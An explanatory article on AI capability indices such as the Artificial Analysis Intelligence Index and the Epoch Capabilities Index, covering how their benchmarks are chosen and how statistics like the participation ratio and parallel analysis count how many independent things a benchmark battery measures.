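# How many independent benchmarks an AI capability index needs, and which benchmarks qualify

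## What is an AI capability index, and why does the number of independent terms matter?

An AI capability index combines a model's scores on several tests into a single number, roughly as a grade-point average combines a student's grades. The tests are the index's terms, and together they make up its battery. Public indices have from nine to more than forty terms. But models that score well on one term tend to score well on the others, so an index with nine or twelve terms may carry only about as much information as one or two unrelated tests. Whether that is a defect depends on what people want from the index.

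### Benchmarks and the score matrix

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. HLE-Diamond, for example, has 1,000 hard questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, and the score is the share a model answers correctly. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and a task counts as solved only if the result passes all its automatic checks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds to the definition that a community of researchers must adopt the tasks and scoring rule as a shared framework for comparing methods.

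A score matrix has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Real matrices have many empty cells because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and its matrix contains 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. A benchmark's coverage is the share of models that have a score on it.

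The simplest way to turn a row of the matrix into one number is to take a weighted average, multiplying each score by its benchmark's weight and adding the results. The scores must be on a common scale, so some have to be converted first. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based largely on comparisons between two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the conversion, which is to subtract 500, divide by 2,000, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. A rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656, which can be averaged with percentage scores.

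Statisticians usually standardise each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean), so that every benchmark has the same spread. Otherwise, a benchmark on which models' scores differ widely affects the average more than one on which they are close together, even if both have the same official weight.

### Two public indices

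The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models and the services that host them, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). In the science category, Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, makes up 10%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version in October, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on CritPt. These scores contributed 8.85 and 6.1 points to the model's total of 58.

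The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research group Epoch AI and has many more terms: Epoch AI counts 41 distinct benchmarks in its documentation, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July. It is not an average. Ho and colleagues, whose method it uses, fit one equation to every filled cell of the score matrix at once:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

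Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score rises with capability. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. Because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, the fit can place all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common. This matters because benchmarks saturate, meaning that leading models eventually score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

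The equation gives each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. Their results show some of what it leaves out, since Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images.

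### Four columns, about two terms

An example with five invented models and four invented benchmarks shows how a set of benchmarks can contain fewer independent terms than benchmarks. "Abstention" here means the share of questions beyond a model's knowledge that it declines to guess on.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Abstention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 20 | 36 | 30.25 |
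| B | 46 | 45 | 24 | 58 | 43.25 |
| C | 44 | 61 | 40 | 62 | 51.75 |
| D | 60 | 59 | 56 | 60 | 58.75 |
| E | 70 | 75 | 60 | 34 | 59.75 |

The models rank in nearly the same order in maths, coding and science. The only differences are that B and C swap places in maths, and C and D swap places in coding. The correlation between two columns measures this similarity. It is 1 if the columns rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises.

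The maths scores lie −20, −4, −6, 10 and 20 points from their mean, and the coding scores lie −20, −10, 6, 4 and 20 points from theirs. The products of these pairs add up to 844, and the squares in each list add up to 952, so the correlation between maths and coding is 844/952, or 0.89. Science correlates at 0.92 with both. Abstention has almost no correlation with any of the three (between −0.05 and −0.01).

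Model E has the highest average, one point ahead of D, despite having the lowest abstention score. It comes first because maths, coding and science measure nearly the same strength, so the average counts that strength three times. If those three are merged into one column, and that column and abstention each get half the weight, D leads with 59.2, C follows with 55.2, and E drops to third with 51.2. Neither ranking is the correct one, since someone may have good reasons to care three times as much about technical skill as about abstention. But readers can't tell from the phrase "an average of four benchmarks" that technical skill gets three times the weight.

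### Principal components and factors

With four columns one can see the overlap by eye. With forty one cannot, and the usual tools are principal components and factors.

We first standardise the four columns, so that each has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 and the table has a total variance of 4. We then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the five models differ most, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. In the toy table, it has weights of about 0.58 each on maths, coding and science and almost none on abstention, and its variance is 2.81, or 70% of the total. The second principal component is the weighted sum that varies most among all those uncorrelated with the first. Here it is almost entirely abstention, with a variance of 1.00. The other two components have variances of 0.11 and 0.07 and reflect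 small disagreements, such as whether B or C is better at maths.

The toy table gives 2.81, 1.00, 0.11 and 0.07. Four unrelated benchmarks would have given 1, 1, 1 and 1, and four copies of one benchmark would have given 4, 0, 0 and 0. The participation ratio, a formula that turns such a list into an effective number of terms, is 1.8 for the toy table.

A principal component summarises the scores, whereas a factor is a guess about an unobserved quantity that several benchmarks all measure in part. Factor analysis splits the variance of each column into a part shared with other columns and a part unique to it. In the toy table, a single factor accounts for 89% of the variance in maths, 89% in coding, 95% in science and almost none in abstention. These shares add up to 2.72, slightly less than the first component's 2.81, because the component also absorbs some of the variance unique to each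 benchmark, including noise. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer factors when the question is what a benchmark measures. The gap between the two totals is small here because the maths, coding and science scores are so closely correlated, and it widens as benchmarks get noisier.

A general factor is one that runs through the whole battery, so that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at all the others. Real batteries have one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed scores for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) of at least 0.76, so the ten look more like the maths, coding and science columns in the toy table than the abstention column. But a factor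 describes a pattern among the models in the table, and another set of models could show a different pattern.

### Thermometers and shopping baskets

Whether any of this overlap is a problem depends on what kind of index one is trying to build.

An index is reflective if its terms are all signs of one underlying quantity, as the readings of four thermometers in one room are all signs of its temperature. The readings should agree, and a thermometer that drifts away from the others is probably broken. If each thermometer is typically off by one degree, and the errors are independent, the average of the four is typically off by only half a degree. Correlation between the terms of a reflective index is welcome because it is evidence that the underlying quantity exists and that the terms measure it. The extra terms serve to average out error, but they stop doing so if the errors are shared. If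 all four thermometers hang above the same radiator, for example, their close agreement is misleading.

A cost-of-living index, by contrast, is formative, meaning that its terms make up the thing it measures. Rent, food and bus fares together are the cost of living, not signs of a hidden factor that makes them all go up, so an index without rent measures something else. The terms need not correlate at all, and when two correlate very strongly, one is mostly redundant. A second brand of bread whose price always moves with the first adds almost no information, and it doubles the influence of bread unless somebody adjusts the weights.

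The two ideas lead to opposite advice about the abstention column in the toy table. A reflective index of technical ability should leave it out, because abstention measures that ability poorly, while maths, coding and science measure it well. In a formative index of how useful a model is at work, abstention may be the most valuable of the four columns, because no other column could replace it, whereas a fourth technical benchmark would mostly repeat the other three.

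The ECI is the closer of the two public indices to a reflective one. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and says it is meant to capture a broad underlying capability rather than specific skills. The Artificial Analysis index is built like a formative one, with a fixed quarter of the weight for each of four areas of work, yet its makers also describe it as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence", a description that suits a reflective index. Many arguments about whether an index has enough terms stem from this ambiguity about which kind of index it is.

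### Who relies on the numbers

Buyers are one group that uses capability indices. Artificial Analysis (2026) presents its site as a way to choose a model and a provider, and it publishes each model's cost next to its score. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but GPT-6.1 Sol cost about an eighth as much per task. To decide whether those three points are worth the money, a buyer needs to know where they come from, which the total does not show. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the remaining six. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes separate formative indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, which weight capabilities by how often work in the field calls for them.

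Forecasters mostly use the ECI, because it covers several years on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Manifold runs a prediction market on the index, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* Ho and colleagues also compared the scale with an outside measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given rate of success. Their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is good evidence that the shared part of the scores measures something beyond the benchmarks themselves, but weaker evidence about any single skill.

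AI laboratories are the newest users of capability indexes. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, with internal benchmarks added, and by that measure its strongest unreleased model reached 186.3 in November 2026, against 179.4 for its best public one. Laboratories are also debating which measurements could serve as limits on development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and would track a composite such as the ECI beside it. If an index has too few independent terms, a buyer who trusts it may overpay for a model. If the index is used as a limit, a model could stay under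 the limit while gaining an ability that none of the terms measure.

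## How do existing indices decide which benchmarks are eligible?

Artificial Analysis picks a small set of tests, runs the models on them itself, and replaces a test when it stops being useful. Epoch AI gathers scores from many sources, and its strictest rules concern whether a model has enough scores. Neither publishes a numerical threshold for including a benchmark, so the best guide to their standards is the changes they have made and the reasons they gave.

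### Artificial Analysis: nine evaluations, often replaced

Artificial Analysis lists these evaluations in version 5 of its Intelligence Index:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What the model does | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produces files for multi-week office projects | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completes workflows across simulated business apps | Yes |
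| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers questions about long professional documents | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes real open-source code | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Does technical jobs by typing commands | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carries out research tasks by typing commands | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solves research-level physics problems | Yes |
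| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answers factual questions | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers hard academic questions | No |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, one for accuracy (weighted 10%) and one for not making up answers (5%), so the nine evaluations produce ten terms. The index is mostly text-based and in English. Artificial Analysis runs 14 other evaluations that it leaves out of the index, including tests of visual reasoning, other languages and health advice, so a benchmark has to be more than usable to be included.

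The battery changed five times in 2026:

| Version | Month | Entered | Left | Evaluations | Private share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 10 | – |
| 4.1 | June | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | 9 | about 20% |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 10 | 40% |
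| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 10 | 45% |
| 5.0 | October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | 9 | 60% |

By the end of October, only four of the ten evaluations in the index in January remained, all as newer versions.

Saturation is the most common reason given for dropping a benchmark. The three tests dropped in January covered general knowledge, programming puzzles and competition mathematics, and VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited them in their marketing. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from that month, described the change as a turn from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because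 it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which it called exceptional but saturated. IFBench lasted only ten months in the index, and AIME 2025 only five.

Artificial Analysis also applies the idea to individual questions. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, and when the benchmark launched, seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis scores models only on the other 40.

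Artificial Analysis made other changes for different reasons. τ³-Banking, in which a model handles customers' banking requests, was in the index from June to September. Artificial Analysis replaced it with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a broader range of business workflows and has a test set that developers cannot see. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight in June, at 20%. Its weight fell to 10% in September, and Artificial Analysis removed it in October together with SciCode and AA-LCR. The announcement does not give a separate reason for each removal.

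### Epoch AI: 59 benchmarks, and a rule about models

The ECI started with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* still gives the number as 41. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which the organisation generates from the running index's settings, gives the current figure as 59, with scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the other 14 from reports by the companies that made the models.

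Some of the 59 entries are closely related. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, has four entries because it has two difficulty levels, each in an old and a new version. If a model has scores on both versions, only the new score counts. ARC-AGI, OSWorld and CL-bench have two entries each.

Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used", but it sets no numerical thresholds for these aims. Its only firm requirement is that scores fit on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out tests that produce only an Elo rating, such as WebDev Arena. Epoch AI then adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the benchmark. On a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its lower tiers, so the best possible score there was 57%,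 and a raw score of 28.5% becomes 50%.

The rule for models is stricter. Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, and its *Methodology* adds that at least four must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after the adjustments. For example, a model with adjusted scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.04 has only three in that range, so it gets no ECI. One more score of 0.50 would admit it, and then all eight would count.

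Although Epoch AI's aims include the word "unsaturated", it deliberately keeps old benchmarks that today's models have outgrown, because a wide range of difficulty makes its estimates more precise. Most of the 14 company-reported benchmarks are of this kind, including HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. They still separate the models of 2023, which helps place those models on the common scale. They wouldn't help an index that averages scores, because a test on which every model in the comparison scores 97% adds the same amount to every total.

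So saturation disqualifies a benchmark from an index of current models but not from a scale that spans several years. Artificial Analysis' approach interrupts the index's time series. The environmental data site Globaia charted progress with the Artificial Analysis index until November 2026, then switched to the ECI because version 5 of the index had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Like the ECI, it estimates one general capability from many evaluations.

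### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic reports its version of the ECI in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) calls it an "internal fork of ECI", and a correction in April 2026 changed the wording to avoid confusion with Epoch AI's public ranking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the name AECI and groups it with the autonomy tests, next to estimates of how much the model speeds up AI research.

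According to *Epoch AI*, an outside reference page, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Keeping benchmarks private keeps their answers out of other companies' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how much the benchmarks overlap. The overlap could be large because the internal benchmarks were written at one company, perhaps for related purposes.

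### What the conditions protect against

Coverage is the most basic condition, since two benchmarks that have no models in common cannot be correlated. Artificial Analysis gets complete coverage by running every benchmark itself, which limits it to a small set of benchmarks and a short history. Epoch AI accepts many missing scores but requires a minimum number for each model.

A benchmark must also leave room for models to improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and, according to *One Capability or Many?*, found nearly half of them saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. An index that never removed benchmarks would accumulate ones that no longer affect the ranking of the top models. A benchmark can also be so hard that almost every model scores near zero. Epoch AI's range of 0.1 to 0.9 guards against both problems.

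Consistent test conditions matter because many models have an effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem and can change their scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at the maximum, while the three best models are within 3 points of each other. Artificial Analysis therefore treats each setting as a separate entry, and it fixes details such as the randomness of the output and how often to retry after a technical failure. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, because it wants to measure the most the model can do. This means one model's row can combine scores from different settings, and the outside leaderboards also have their own procedures.

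The private share is growing because answers leak. Questions and solutions posted online can end up in training data, and a developer can also tune a model to a public test without copying any answers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 to version 5, the best open-weight model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Harder tasks probably explain a good part of that drop, since the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. Hiding the answers may also have contributed.

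Company-reported scores carry a different risk, because a company can leave out the tests on which its model did badly. To reduce this risk, Epoch AI mixes these scores with its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which are published however well or badly the model does.

Grading can introduce measurement error, as can the questions. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its evaluations and corrected scoring mistakes in τ³-Banking. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but one gained 2.7. A month later, Artificial Analysis found that SciCode's 60-second time limit had been failing correct but slow programs, and raised the limit to 300 seconds.

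Small tests also add sampling error. If the 40 CritPt problems are a sample from a larger pool of similar problems, a score of 61% has a standard error of up to about 8 points, or 0.8 points on the index at CritPt's weight of 10%. That is close to Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead in the October ranking, although part of the error cancels out when two models are tested on the same problems.

Of the conditions for eligibility, validity has the least evidence behind it. A test is valid if it measures what its name claims. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters*. According to *One Capability or Many?*, they found that 53.4% came with any evidence of validity, which leaves about 207 with none, and that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These figures describe benchmarks in general, and the few in a well-known index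 may be better than average, but neither Artificial Analysis nor Epoch AI requires evidence of validity for inclusion.

Artificial Analysis looks for realistic tasks. FrontierCode counts a change to a program as a success only if the program's maintainer would accept it, which is closer to the real job than a programming puzzle is. But a realistic task can still be a poor guide to a whole profession. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience a combined 45% to 70% of the weight in each of its six indices for professional fields. The factual questions in AA-Omniscience differ by field, but the office projects in AA-Briefcase have the general name "agentic knowledge work" in all six.

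### The missing condition

A benchmark could meet all these conditions and still nearly duplicate another benchmark in the same index. Epoch AI says it aims for diversity but sets no test for it. In a separate analysis, it measured the overlap between its benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, but it does not use that analysis to decide which benchmarks to include.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to economic and social indices that compare countries. It gives five grounds for choosing an indicator: analytical soundness, measurability, the number of countries with data, relevance to the subject, and the indicator's relationship to the other indicators. The AI indices have some version of the first four. For the fifth, the handbook recommends studying the correlations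 before setting any weights, because including two strongly correlated indicators may count the same thing twice. It allows some correlation, since measures of one subject nearly always correlate somewhat, and leaves the compiler to decide how much is too much.

The lack of such a rule matters less for the ECI, which is mostly reflective, than for the Artificial Analysis index, which is built like a formative one.

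### A coverage rule at work

*One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu's study of Artificial Analysis' data, uses a coverage rule to choose benchmarks and model configurations. Zhu started with the public leaderboard of 6 July 2026, which had 14 candidate benchmarks and 548 configurations (one model at one effort setting each). Zhu fixed the rule before looking at any scores. A benchmark needed scores for at least 60 configurations, and a configuration needed scores on at least eight of the benchmarks that passed.

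Thirteen benchmarks passed, and one failed: APEX-Agents, in which models carry out long professional tasks, had only 26 scores. Zhu then excluded MMMU-Pro, although its 204 scores easily met the minimum. It was the only test that involved images, and many models had no score on it. Ninety-six configurations had scores on all twelve remaining benchmarks. Requiring MMMU-Pro as well would have left at most 66.

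Both decisions were sensible for a study of correlations, which needs many complete rows, but they left the battery with no images and one fewer test of long professional tasks. A minimum of 125 scores would also have removed GDPval (117 scores), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (121) and τ³-Banking (112), three of the four remaining benchmarks of paid work and agentic tasks. GPQA Diamond, SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam, all written as academic questions or coding problems, had more than 500 scores each.

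Coverage rules favour tests that are old, cheap to run, and open to any model that can read text. A new kind of test starts with few scores, especially if it is expensive to run or needs images. Having few scores also makes it hard to show that the test adds something new, because it takes more data to show that a benchmark is unrelated to the others than to show that it is nearly a duplicate. With 26 models, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.07 if the true value is 0.8, but about 0.2 if the true value is zero.

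It is harder to say whether the rule removed the least redundant benchmarks. Removing APEX-Agents may have lost little independent information, since the four remaining benchmarks of its kind correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. MMMU-Pro is more likely to have added independent information because it was the only test with images, but its scores may still be redundant if models that do well on the other benchmarks also do well on images.

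The evidence is better for the removals that Artificial Analysis made for saturation. Zhu also grouped the twelve benchmarks by how closely their scores correlated. Ten fell into one block, and IFBench and τ²-Bench fell outside it. Artificial Analysis had dropped both from the index three weeks earlier, in its June update, for reasons unrelated to correlation: IFBench was saturated, and τ³-Banking replaced τ²-Bench because it had harder tasks and separated the leading models better. All nine evaluations in the updated index, including τ³-Banking, are inside the block.

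Saturation may have made them atypical. When the best models all score near the maximum, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which does not correlate with scores on other benchmarks. IFBench also looks less unusual in another of Zhu's analyses, which removed the trend over time and split the scores into three factors. In that analysis, IFBench belonged to the same factor as GPQA Diamond, the next benchmark that Artificial Analysis dropped as saturated.

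## How is the number of independent terms computed?

A rule against near-duplicate benchmarks would need a way to count how many different things a set of benchmarks measures. Statisticians have several methods, which can give answers as far apart as 1.5 and 8 for the same scores. Most start from the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between each pair of benchmarks.

### From a correlation matrix to a count

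The variances of the principal components are the eigenvalues of this matrix. For the toy table of maths, coding, science and abstention, they were 2.81, 1.00, 0.11 and 0.07. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to the number of benchmarks, so batteries differ in how evenly that total is spread across the components.

The participation ratio turns this evenness into a number. With eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ it is

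$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

In the toy table, the eigenvalues add up to 4, and the square of that sum is 16. Their squares add up to 8.9, so the number of independent terms is 16/8.9, or about 1.8. Four unrelated benchmarks would give 16/4 = 4, and four copies of one benchmark would give 16/16 = 1.

The formula comes from physics, and neuroscientists use it to describe recordings of many neurons at once. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, applied it to AI benchmarks. The result need not be a whole number. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, warns that a value of 2 does not mean the data lie on a plane. One large component and a long tail of small ones can also give 2.

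### Why extra terms stop adding

There is a way to get the participation ratio without finding any eigenvalues. The squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. Suppose there are $k$ terms and every pair correlates at $r$. The diagonal contributes $k$ ones, and the other $k(k-1)$ entries contribute $r^2$ each, so

$$\text{PR} = \frac{k^2}{k + k(k-1)r^2} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r^2}$$

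Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, derived this formula for groups of neurons. Dividing the top and bottom by $k$ gives

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}$$

As $k$ grows, the second part of the denominator shrinks towards zero, and the ratio approaches $1/r^2$ without ever exceeding it.

| Terms ($k$) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.79 |
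|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.53 |
| 40 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 1.58 |
| Ceiling | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.60 |

The last column uses the average rank correlation that *One Capability or Many?* found among twelve benchmarks. At that correlation, going from four terms to forty adds less than a fifth of an independent term.

Real correlations differ from one another, so $r^2$ in the formula has to be the average of the squared correlations, which is larger than the square of the average correlation. In the toy table the average correlation is 0.44, and putting 0.44 into the formula gives 2.5 instead of the correct 1.8. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* gives a version of the formula with separate parts for the average covariance and the spread of the covariances, both of which lower the count. Suppose a large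 battery consists of two equal groups, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group and 0.2 between them. The average correlation is 0.5, but the ceiling is 2.9, not the 4 that 0.5 would give. A battery's average correlation therefore gives only an upper limit on its number of independent terms.

The ceiling also holds only if new terms resemble the old ones. Mazzucato and colleagues show that with $Q$ groups of terms, each correlated at $r$ internally and unrelated to the other groups, the ceiling is $Q/r^2$. Adding benchmarks from the same family would leave the ceiling in the last column at 1.6, but adding a second, unrelated family would raise it to 3.2.

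### Counting for an average, and counting by entropy

A different formula applies to the error of an average. If $k$ errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, their average has a variance of $1/k$. If every pair of errors correlates at $r$, the variance is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$. The average is then only as accurate as one of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent terms. Here the ceiling is $1/r$, which is lower than $1/r^2$ for any correlation between 0 and 1.

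Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to a panel of nine AI models acting as judges, which classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Measured against the majority view of 100 people, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. That makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies the same limit to a pool of 13 AI judges. The average correlation was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.0 and 1.4 independent ones, respectively.

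The participation ratio for Kohli's panel would be about 3.9. The two numbers don't conflict, because the judges' mistakes vary in roughly four different ways, but one of these is a tendency to be wrong together, which averaging cannot remove.

This formula uses the correlation between errors, and the correlation between scores is a poor substitute. The scores of two benchmarks may correlate at 0.79 because both measure a real ability, while their errors (from having a limited number of questions, for instance) are nearly independent. Averaging twelve such benchmarks reduces the error almost as much as averaging twelve independent ones. Putting 0.79 into the formula for twelve benchmarks gives 1.2 independent terms, which would be right only if everything the benchmarks shared were error.

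The entropy-based effective rank is another way to measure how evenly the components share the variance. Let $p_i$ be each eigenvalue's share of the total. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank equals the participation ratio when all components with nonzero variance have the same variance. Otherwise it is higher, because it gives small components more weight. For the toy table it is 2.1. Del Giudice places both in one family of measures, the lowest of which is the number of terms divided by the largest eigenvalue (1.4 for the toy table). If all the correlations are equal, this lowest measure matches the formula for averages. Kohli used it as a check and got 2.16. The measures can give very different results. In Del Giudice's example, scores on 30 personality traits for 617,180 people have an effective rank of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and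 a count of 4.4 by the largest eigenvalue alone.

This table gives the count for averages and the effective rank for the same equal correlations as before:

| Terms ($k$) | Average, r = 0.5 | Average, r = 0.79 | Effective rank, r = 0.5 | Effective rank, r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.19 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.23 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.24 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
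| Ceiling | 2.0 | 1.27 | none | none |

The effective rank has no ceiling because every new term has some variance that it doesn't share with the others. Squaring makes these small amounts almost negligible in the participation ratio, but they keep adding up in the entropy formula. Del Giudice recommends the effective rank for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious alternative. Sha and Zhao prefer the participation ratio for benchmarks because overcounting would make people overconfident about a battery's breadth. The participation ratio seems the better choice for an index, since the part of a benchmark's score that no other benchmark shares may be noise rather than a distinct skill.

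### Rules that return whole numbers

Researchers who want to know how many factors a battery has need a whole number, and so a rule for where to stop.

The oldest common rule, the Kaiser rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. This cutoff can be arbitrary. In the toy table, the second eigenvalue is 1.00, so whether the rule keeps one component or two depends on the digits lost in rounding.

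Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with a simulated one. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real table, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds a set share, typically 95%, of the random eigenvalues in the same position. In *One Capability or Many?*, which uses twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, this rule keeps only one component, because the first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79 and the second was 0.91 against 1.57.

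But the second component had little chance of passing. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, and the first left only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second needed 64% of that remainder to reach the threshold of 1.57. It had 37%, about four times an equal share. Del Giudice notes that parallel analysis can find too few factors when the factors are strongly correlated, and AI benchmarks are a clear case of this.

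A third kind of rule keeps the fewest components that together explain a chosen share of the variance. In the same data, the first component explains 79.4% and the second 7.6%. A target of 75% therefore gives one component, 80% or 85% gives two, and 90% gives at least three. The Bayesian information criterion, which instead weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters, selects four factors for these scores.

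*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combined the Kaiser rule with a target of 85% and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The paper presents eight as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, not as the one correct number, and reports that the structure holds up when the tasks and models change. Still, the scores of 60 models on 44 unrelated tasks would produce eigenvalues of up to about 3.4 by chance, so an eigenvalue just above 1 is weak evidence of a separate skill.

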